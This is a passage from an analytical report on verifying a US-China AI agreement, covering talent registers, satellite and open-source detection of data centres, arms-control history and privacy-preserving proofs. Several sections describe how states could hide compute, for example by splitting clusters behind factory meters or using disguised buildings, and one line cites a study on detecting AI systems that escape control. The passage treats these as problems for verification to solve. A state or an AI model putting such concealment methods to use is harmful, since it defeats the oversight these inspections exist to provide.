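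Discrimination by nationality is harder to avoid, because existing controls such as deemed-export licences depend on nationality. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics complained that it encouraged suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent. An agreement could instead define its list by role, such as everyone who has directed a training run above a certain size, whatever their nationality. Even then, foreign nationals will probably make up most of the register if only moves between countries trigger a notice. Recording domestic moves as well would be fairer but would mean watching more people.

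Researchers may also fear losing their freedom to change jobs and publish. A treaty could require notice rather than permission, accept notices after a move, and forbid governments from using them to stop anyone. It could also leave out publications, since anyone can read them. China's travel controls are a reason to doubt that the ban on stopping people would last. If Bloomberg's sources are right, controls that once applied to academics, nuclear scientists and state employees have spread to private AI companies and then to relatives. A government that already decides who may leave could claim to have stopped someone for another reason. The best protection is probably to limit the list to a few hundred people who have run the largest training jobs, leaving out students and ordinary engineers.

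A register that lists the most capable people would also help foreign intelligence services decide whom to approach. Semafor mentions a student newspaper's interviews with Chinese students at Stanford who described pressure and threats to make them spy for Beijing. Companies could use the register for recruitment too. Supporters can reply that developers have already published many of the names. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 alone lists 287 contributors. But a register would be more current, and it would include people in secret government projects whose names have never been published.

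States could send the inspectorate codes instead of names, so that it could recognise the same person in two declarations without knowing the person's identity. An ordinary hash would not hide the names, because a spy could hash the names of a few thousand known researchers and look for matches. The code would need a secret key, which the inspectorate would have to guard as carefully as the names themselves.

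## What can outsiders learn from papers, job advertisements, company records and satellite images?

Even without a register of a rival's AI specialists, a government can read what they publish. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means findings drawn from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as papers, company filings and commercial satellite images. The term is unrelated to open-source software. OSINT requires no treaty or consent from the country under study, and a government can share the findings without exposing a spy.

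### How an open-source investigation works

Analysts start with a hypothesis that evidence could disprove, for example that a company is running 50,000 AI chips in a certain district. They list the traces this would leave and consider what else could leave them. Then they collect evidence and compare independent sources. Ten news articles that repeat one press release count as one source. Finally, they say how confident they are, preferably with a range.

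*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so the buildings themselves did little to show which zones held AI servers. But AI servers are often more than ten times as power-dense as ordinary ones and need much more cooling. The west and south zones had many cooling towers and the north zone had few, so Cottier and Bye left the north zone out.

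That left four finished buildings. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is moving, and one image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the images, also mentions cars parked outside one of the buildings.

The visible cooling equipment could support about 286 megawatts of computing in the four buildings. Satellite images cannot show whether racks are empty, so Epoch AI multiplied this capacity by the area's reported occupancy rate, about 76%. Cottier and Bye never saw the chips, so they inferred the types from Huawei's estimated sales. They estimated that the three running buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This would be about 11% of Huawei's sales of the main chip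 type, which is plausible, but the check is not independent because the count used the same sales estimates.

At 40% utilisation over 90 days, the interval corresponds to training runs of roughly 1.1 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector could therefore be fairly confident that the site could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could not tell whether it could exceed one of 3 × 10²⁶. The interval also assumes Huawei chips. If the racks held smuggled Nvidia B200s, which do much more computation per watt, the same power could support more than 200,000 H100-equivalents.

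Other open sources on AI have different delays and weaknesses.

| Source | What it can show | Usual delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and author lists | Methods, teams and links between institutions | Months after the work | Companies leave out their best methods, and databases confuse people with the same name |
| Code and model releases | What a model can do, and part of how it works | Weeks or months after training | A distilled model can make its developer look more skilled than it is |
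| Job advertisements and professional profiles | Skills an employer wants, and moves between employers | Advertisements often come before the work, profiles whenever people update them | Some advertised jobs do not exist, and some people keep no profile |
| Patents | Designs for chips, cooling and training | Usually 18 months after filing | Companies patent ideas they never use and keep others secret |
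| Procurement notices and company filings | Purchases, owners and spending | Weeks for notices, up to a year or more for accounts | Shell companies and resellers hide the real buyer |
| Power and building permits | Address, planned size and backup power | Often months or years before opening | Plans change, and many authorities publish nothing |
| Commercial satellite images | Construction, cooling and signs of operation | Days to months | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

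The engineer who took a compute-saving method abroad might list the new job on a professional profile and, months later, appear on a paper with a new affiliation. But outsiders would learn the method only if the new employer published it.

### How accurate are the satellite estimates?

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres is the largest public exercise of this kind. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the estimate at 46% by December 3, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the compute it misses is not necessarily hidden, and its coverage does not measure how likely a government would be to find a secret site.

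Most satellite searches for AI data centres begin with a tip. After reading in the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers checked images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together usually distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

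Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Where Epoch AI had a reference figure from another source, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, it had used the same figures to adjust its model, so this was an easier test than a comparison with new data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would then usually be between about 70 and 140 megawatts.

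Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The researchers noticed because no building of that size could use so much power. A mistake that produced a believable number would be harder to catch without a second source. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six sources, which gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147.

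Some sites give analysts less to measure. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab, planned for up to 800 megawatts, where the team learned by visiting that the cooling design has no central chillers. A visit can correct an estimate made from satellite images, although visitors to a secret project would see only what their hosts allowed.

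### Small and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite searches can find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, because smaller sites have less distinctive cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images, which found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample is small, but the result fits this explanation.

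These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data centre would be possible but very hard to maintain, and that satellites would probably detect its construction more easily than the finished site. An ordinary industrial building would be a simpler disguise, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there.

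A state could also divide a project among many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a cluster of roughly 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts. Satellites should find the cluster if it is all in one place, but they would be little use if the state split it into small "islands" of chips behind the electricity meters of much larger factories. Inspectors might then have to visit factories at random. If 50 of 5,000 suitable factories contained an island, about 300 visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

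Construction is therefore the best time to look. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so outsiders had about 20 months to notice the construction. The first 120 megawatts at the Ulanqab campus took less than a year to build.

Even a clear image of a finished site may not show whether a treaty is being followed. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The cooling at Horinger suggests that analysts sometimes can, at least for large sites, but the fans run much the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Outsiders often do not know who is using the chips, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from larger companies, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret.

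### Permits, filings and job advertisements

Documents can fill some of these gaps. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings. Generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though it is sometimes much lower at the largest AI sites. In China, a local government announced that a fourth Horinger building had completed its acceptance filing in September 2026, a month after the last satellite image. Epoch AI used the announcement to estimate that the building would open in December.

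Owners can use holding companies to make documents hard to trace to them. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, which sells data on these projects, gives the example of Wildcat LLC, a holding company that Meta used. There is also no downloadable public queue of planned data centres like the one for American power plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends checking them independently against satellite images.

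Official statistics need checking too, even when they are reported honestly. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a Xinhua story on People's Daily Online, put Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that counts 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to roughly 363,000 H100s. If it counts 8-bit operations, which the same chips perform twice as fast, it is equivalent to about half as many, so an analyst who guessed the wrong format would be off by a factor of two.

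Procurement notices can connect a buyer to particular hardware. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources might help detect AI systems that escape control, a specialist in satellite analysis suggested combining images with announcements of chip purchases. Job advertisements are weaker evidence, but they come early. If a company that had declared no large training run advertised for people to manage training on 20,000 chips, inspectors would have a reason to ask about it. The company could avoid this by recruiting privately, and it could also advertise jobs it didn't intend to fill.

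### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

Author lists are the best open source of information about people. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that lists authors' publications and institutions, to look up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They could analyse 211 of them and had institutions for 201 of those.

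Of these 201, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one, most of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston linked the 49 to 65 American institutions in 26 states. No institution had more than three of them, so none could have seen much of the pattern from its own records. Anyone can map such links from published papers, which gives open sources an advantage over a single university's or company's files.

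The Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers in June 2026. It covered seven papers and 356 authors, and its findings were much the same. Of the 271 authors with known institutions, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

Author lists can also show how a company organises its staff. The DeepSeek-V3 paper listed 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, with two more in mixed roles. If China had declared only 60 researchers at DeepSeek that year, inspectors could have used the paper to question that figure.

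The data on careers are less reliable. Zegart and Johnston do not describe checking that each OpenAlex profile belonged to the right person, and some entries look wrong. They list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but the biographical article *Liang Wenfeng* lists only Zhejiang University for both of his degrees. Their list of current employers includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who had just built a language model. OpenAlex most likely combined the records of people with the same name.

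Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found that such errors are common. They compared OpenAlex with a reference list of publications by 900 Chinese scholars. Of these scholars, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. Many profiles also included other people's papers. One profile, for a Zhiguo Zhang, had three unrelated sets of institutions and probably combined three people. AI agents compiled the reference list by searching the web, so it may contain errors too. In May 2026, users in the online discussion *Significant errors in author information* were still reporting OpenAlex identities shared by different people.

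Merged profiles are a particular problem for studies of migration, because two people with the same name in two countries look like one person who moved. If one in ten of the DeepSeek authors who had never been at an American institution had been credited with a namesake's American job, about 17 of the 49 American links would be false. The finding that more than half of the authors had never left China is safer, because merged profiles would make that share look too low. But the data would miss time abroad if a student took a degree there without publishing, which would make the share look too high.

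Researchers could find out how much this matters by checking profiles manually. If they compared 50 randomly chosen profiles with the authors' CVs and found five mistakes, the error rate would probably be between 3% and 22%. Inspectors should do at least this check before treating a recorded career as evidence, because otherwise a hospital scientist who shares a name with a DeepSeek engineer could come under suspicion.

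### When scientists stop publishing

Outsiders can sometimes learn from the absence of papers. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He got hold of some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb too.

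Flyorov was right, but Moscow already had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* recounts that Soviet spies had reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, both scientists and intelligence reports led Stalin to start a small programme. The silence in the journals and the secret intelligence supported the same conclusion, though the story is often told as a triumph of reading journals.

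Silence about fission was strong evidence in 1942 because it had few other explanations. Physicists in several countries had been racing to publish on this new and exciting subject, and hardly anyone had a commercial reason to stop. The main alternative explanation was the war, which moved many physicists to other work such as radar.

How strongly a halt in publishing suggests a secret project depends on how much more likely the halt is if the project exists than if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret project. If a halt is 20 times as likely with a project as without one, seeing a halt should raise the analyst's estimate to about 69%. If companies would probably have stopped publishing anyway, a halt might be only 1.5 times as likely with a project, and the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

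AI today is closer to the second case. OpenAI's 2023 paper on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware and the compute used to train it, citing competition as well as safety.

When researchers stop publishing, it would still sometimes be worth investigating. DeepSeek has continued to publish detailed papers, so a sudden stop there would be more surprising than continued secrecy at OpenAI. Even more surprising would be if researchers at several universities stopped publishing on the same subject in the same year, especially if they had not moved to companies. Analysts would need to record normal publishing habits beforehand, or they would be tempted to find a pattern in any gap. Even then, they might learn from a gap that something had changed, but not what the researchers were now doing.

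### Proposals for an open-source centre

Much of this work needs people who can read Chinese technical papers and follow the same institutions for years. Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed that the United States create a National Science and Technology Analysis Center to do it full-time from open sources. Hannas and Chang, whose account of legal transfer channels rests largely on such material, argue that American agencies mostly use open sources to support secret reporting, while China turns to them first.

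A national centre would help one government understand its rivals, but other parties to a treaty might not trust its conclusions. An international inspectorate could have its own unit to follow up public evidence, as the IAEA followed up Egypt's published nuclear papers. The unit could publish its sources so that the accused state and its accuser could check the reasoning. This would be especially useful to smaller countries without satellites or spies. The unit would still need staff acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, and it would have to decide when a suspicious pattern was strong enough to mention publicly.

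Access is a growing problem for either kind of centre. In 2023, the Chinese academic database CNKI and the financial data company Wind restricted some foreign users' access. A state can close a source much faster than analysts can find another. Successful studies may even encourage closures by showing officials what foreigners are learning. They also show evaders what to hide, such as the data centre fans, generators and substations described in Epoch AI's guide.

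A treaty could require states to keep certain sources open, such as company registers, building permits and patents. Universities and companies would probably object less to this than to inspections, because most of the material is already public. But a state could still plant false information. A ministry could publish a building permit that understates the size of a large site, or have scientists publish papers on old methods while they work on new ones. Analysts can guard against this by giving more weight to evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a 100-megawatt cooling system, which would also attract attention, than to job advertisements, which cost almost nothing to fake.

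Outsiders can already use satellite images and other open sources to check some declarations, such as the number and size of large data centres. Baker and colleagues classify these sources as "less robust" supplements to their six main layers of verification. That is probably right for a treaty that limits what chips compute, since outsiders cannot see that in any public record. But most of the six layers need inspectors, instruments or cooperative employees, and no agreement yet provides any of these.

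### What AI tools add

AI has made these sources much cheaper to read. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find and search local permit databases, although its researchers still inspect some documents by hand. Language models can also translate thousands of papers, procurement notices and job advertisements, and compare names, addresses and dates across them. This makes it practical to follow small companies that nobody would have paid an analyst to watch.

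Searching a whole country for hidden sites is harder, because almost none of the buildings checked will contain one. Suppose a program checks 100,000 industrial buildings, ten of which hide a data centre. If it recognises 90% of the hidden sites and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other buildings, it will produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts could shorten the list using permits, power records and newer images, but that work has to be done before a government accuses anyone. *Signals in the Noise* quotes an AI security engineer who said "we never really succeeded at that" about years of attempts to flag odd server or browser behaviour automatically.

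States can use the same tools to hide. A language model can write a thousand believable job advertisements or a set of company records for a firm that does not exist. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models this competition for secret nuclear programmes. It gives the probability of detection as

1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × *g*)),

where *g* measures how far detection technology is ahead of concealment. When the two are level, the chance of detection is 50%, and it reaches 90% only when *g* is about 5.5. The 0.4 is an assumption, chosen to fit the IAEA's targets, and nobody has measured *g* for AI projects. The formula does make clear that better tools for analysts raise the chance of detection only if the tools for hiding improve more slowly.

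## How much certainty would the combined evidence give, and what would states have to reveal to get it?

Looking for violations in people's careers can produce mostly false alarms, as can looking for hidden data centres among ordinary buildings, because almost every case is innocent. Suppose 10,000 AI specialists change jobs in a year, and ten of the moves serve a violation, for example by staffing a secret training run. Suppose also that an indicator, such as a move to a company with no declared need for that skill, flags 90% of these ten moves and 5% of the other 9,990. Inspectors would have about 509 flagged moves, and fewer than 2% of them would serve a violation.

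A second indicator with the same error rates would help a lot if it misclassified different people. The table shows what inspectors could expect if they required one, two or three independent flags.

| Flags required | Moves with that many flags | Moves that matter | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 508.5 | 9.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 33.1 | 8.1 | 24% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 85% |

Each extra flag also makes inspectors miss more of the ten moves they are looking for.

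Real indicators are rarely independent. An engineer who leaves a famous laboratory for a secretive start-up may get a large pay rise, stop publishing and stop updating a professional profile. These are all signs of a secret state project, but a start-up that pays well and guards its methods would cause them too. If the second indicator flags half of the innocent people flagged by the first, about 258 moves have both flags and only 3% of them matter. Errors in the data also make indicators less independent. If a database has merged two people with the same name, every indicator that uses it will be wrong about them.

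Lawful job moves are therefore much more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving guilt. Inspectors who looked into the 33 moves with two independent flags would find about eight of the ten that matter, whereas 33 moves picked at random would probably include none. Inspecting an innocent company wastes a few days, but falsely accusing a government could end the agreement. Changing jobs isn't a violation under most agreements, so the proof would have to come from chips, records or a witness.

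A government can also conclude less from finding nothing when its searches are not independent. If a search has a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre that exists, finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion to 11%. Three such searches lower it to 3% if they are independent, but only to 11% if the same precautions would defeat all three. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could detect by combining every method, but they use the roughly one million chips that might be untraceable as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If one project had all those chips and each was as fast as an H100, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

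Baker and colleagues expect states could probably get around the three hardware layers of their system until research has made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are available soonest, but they are also the most likely to fail together, because all three work less well if a state controls its staff tightly.

### What is a significant violation, and when is it too late?

Arms control has never required certainty. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the usual American standard was to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A treaty can meet this standard even if small violations go undetected.

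The IAEA has set numbers for both parts of the standard for nuclear material. A "significant quantity" is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might require. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is nearly ready to use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These deadlines reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb.

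AI has no fixed quantity like this, but negotiators could judge a violation by how many years' lead it gives the violator. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by three each year, a state that secretly uses three times the permitted compute gets a model that others could build legally a year later. The lead in years is the logarithm of the ratio of compute used to compute permitted, divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

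| Size of the secret run | Lead if compute needs fall threefold a year | Lead if they fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the limit | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 2 times the limit | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times the limit | 25 months | 12 months |

By this measure, a run 10% over the limit hardly matters, and inspectors could concentrate on runs several times over the limit. But even a short lead could be dangerous, because a state might need only a few weeks to find serious flaws in another country's software. It could also use a model that is good at AI research to extend the lead.

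"In time" is even harder to define. Between the world wars, a battleship took years to build, so other navies could notice a violation and start building their own. A large training run may take only 90 days. If inspectors notice it after 30 days and spend 30 more on questions and visits, and governments then take another 30 to decide what to do, the model will be finished. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only at this stage "provides information, not a warning". By then the state can copy the weights to places nobody knows about.

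How early the warning must come also depends on the response. Training a rival model could take as long as the violation itself, while a government with a plan ready could start protecting its power grid and banks within days. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* sets a looser deadline, which is to discover secret computing before general progress makes the results less valuable. That deadline suits the slow, scattered projects the paper considers, which might take up to two years, better than a three-month run on one large cluster.

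The same paper calls the choice of a detection goal largely political, and thinks it should depend on how the potential cheat sees the risk. A rational government cheats only if the probability of getting caught, times the penalty, is less than the probability of escaping, times the gain. To deter it, the probability of detection must therefore be at least

gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value the gain so highly that no realistic inspection system would deter it. But deterrence depends on how likely the government thinks detection is, so inspectors may deter more cheating than they could catch.

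### How could a regime handle ambiguous findings?

Inspectors will often find something odd that has an innocent explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a private forum for such cases, the Standing Consultative Commission, after their first agreements on nuclear arms in 1972. A year later, American intelligence noticed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design. The Soviet Union said they were for launch control and would not hold missiles. The United States kept watching and eventually accepted the explanation.

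Another case went on much longer. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one of that type. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. The parties to an AI agreement could not wait even six months for an answer.

Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China govern jointly. It would check records of chip activity against chip inventories, and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. If it noticed specialists gathering at a company with no declared run, it could first privately ask the company's government for an explanation within perhaps a week. The company might show that it had hired them to run a customer's declared project. If the explanation didn't fit the chip records,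 inspectors could visit the data centre and check the disputed machines without seeing the rest.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, includes consultation and review after an incident. Its technical subgroups would bring together officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. IAPS designed the dialogue for incidents, but the same people could discuss an unexplained power-meter reading before it became a diplomatic dispute.

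A state may also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and that the other parties could presume the state was hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise a guilty state could keep refusing until its training run had finished.

The parties would also have to agree on the consequences beforehand. Daley suggests a graduated series that could include more intensive inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. More inspections do little harm to an innocent state, which matters when most alarms are false, but a guilty state might accept them and continue its violation. The agreement could therefore require operators to pause a disputed job during the inquiry. This would prevent a guilty company from finishing the job, though an innocent one would lose some computing time. The power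 to stop a rival's computers would be dangerous if misused. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve their use.

### What do inspections reveal besides compliance?

Governments can badly misread a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors, as they did with Iraq. After the Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes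 also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security.

Coe and Vaynman see this as an example of a general trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to assure one side that the other is not cheating, but not so much that the first side could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

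Their model makes the first requirement precise. In each period, a state can pay a cost *k* to cheat. Its project succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Leaving out a factor that discounts the future, an agreement can deter cheating if

[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Here *S* is what the two sides save by having the agreement, which is the most the cheat can lose when it ends. *G* is how much better off the cheat is if its project succeeds than if it is caught and punished. Inspectors must detect a larger share of failed attempts when the project is more likely to succeed in each period. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If the chance of success per period is 20%, inspectors must be able to detect at least 63% of failed attempts. If it is 25%, they must detect at least 87%.

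The model assumes, poorly for AI, that everyone learns immediately when a project succeeds, because the state wants to use its new power in bargaining. This assumption is why *λ* appears on the left-hand side. But a state that used a secret model to break into foreign computers would prefer to say nothing. If nobody notices a success, the *λ* on the left-hand side disappears, and with a 20% chance of success the required detection rate rises from 63% to 88%.

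The second requirement sets an upper limit on inspection. The more inspectors learn about a state's weaknesses, the more tempted the other side is to exploit those weaknesses instead of keeping the agreement. False alarms make matters worse, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Coe and Vaynman find that a few false alarms would not change their main results, but that a deal gets harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

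The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the trade-off because spies and newspapers could count large warships without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected partly because the inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". China might have a similar reason to refuse a full count of its AI chips. If it has fewer than its rivals think, the count would show how far behind it is.

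The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles reduced the trade-off. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both sides knew some violations might go undetected, but they thought inspectors would see enough.

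Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. Governments also had other reasons to build weapons, so not all of that spending can be attributed to the trade-off. But the cases do include governments that rejected inspections because they feared what inspectors might learn, even when they had no forbidden weapons to hide.

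For AI, the price depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What else it could give away | A way to limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How much computing a state has, and where an enemy could attack it | Serial numbers in coded form, which inspectors open only for spot checks |
| Records of what chips compute | Training methods, the pace of experiments and military work | An automatic check that reports only whether the rule was kept |
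| Power readings | Breakdowns and work schedules | Analysis on site that sends out only alarms |
| Interviews | Trade secrets and gaps in security | Questions agreed in advance |
| Hiring and investment records | Whom to recruit, and which skills a state lacks | Totals, or coded names |

Each of these limits also reduces certainty somewhat. If serial numbers are coded, for example, a government cannot use its own intelligence to look for missing chips until an inspector opens the codes.

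A neutral inspectorate could in principle see everything and tell the other side only whether the inspected state had complied, but both governments would have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may fear that the inspectors are biased or that its rival has recruited some of them, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the only kind that required on-site inspections, because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

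Daley, who retells this story, stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. They also disagreed about other issues, such as how inspections should work, so an offer of five would not necessarily have saved the ban.

Opponents of a test ban also used a real technical problem, which is that a bomb set off inside a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Whether a state could hide a test this way depended on the rock, the size of the cavity and the other traces that digging it would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made hiding easiest and argued that any remaining chance made the ban unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test and what would happen to a state caught trying. Daley expects critics of compute limits to argue similarly,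 treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification cannot work.

Daley's main claim is that solving one problem in AI verification can worsen another. Suppose a laboratory agrees to report how many chip-hours it uses each day. A rival's analysts feed the reports into an AI system, together with satellite images and job advertisements, to look for hidden training. The system helps them find more violations, but they can also use it to work out when the laboratory will finish its next model. The laboratory's government responds by allowing only monthly reports. The rival is then less certain about compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement demand more access. The laboratory's government also worries about stored reports, because a future system may extract more from them than today's can.

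Nobody can test this claim on an AI agreement yet. In the missile treaty, the American sensor reduced what inspectors would learn and made agreement easier, which suggests that the process can also work in reverse. Soviet leaders also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. AI systems may be a harder case, because they can combine many harmless-looking facts.

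To slow this process, Daley proposes designing each check so that the inspected state can see what the check collected, kept and passed on. Daley also proposes that a jointly trusted panel test possible ways of cheating and publish how likely they are to work, while keeping the details secret. Critics could still point to a weakness, but they could not exaggerate it so easily. Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, and their ideas later went into the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. That work took two decades, which Daley considers far too long for AI.

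### Can a state prove compliance without revealing the model?

Some techniques might give more certainty without exposing more secrets. The most ambitious is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could publish a coded fingerprint of an approved model, then prove to an inspector that a particular answer came from that model without revealing anything about its weights. Confidential computing and rerunning calculations on trusted chips serve a similar purpose with less mathematics, but the parties have to trust the hardware.

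These methods suit some agreements better than others. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes checks that monitored chips run only permitted models. These checks could support a worldwide pause on training, and inspectors would not have to judge training methods because no training would be permitted on those chips. Checking that training stays within a limit is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. A government that wanted to keep improving its medical models, for example, might reject a pause but accept a limit. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not argue for abandoning it.

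Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If a rival may repeatedly ask whether a training run was above a given size, twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify one value out of a million. The agreement therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the content of the answers. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but that work has not shown that the same approach would succeed for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

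A proof also covers only the records that the state provides. It can show that a declared job followed the rules, but it cannot rule out a second data centre or show what an engineer taught new colleagues. Governments would still have to search for undeclared sites and decide how much doubt to accept.

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published the most relevant joint work so far, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For instance, inspectors could check the claim that a company ran a certain test on a certain model before releasing it, but "this model is safe" is too vague to check.

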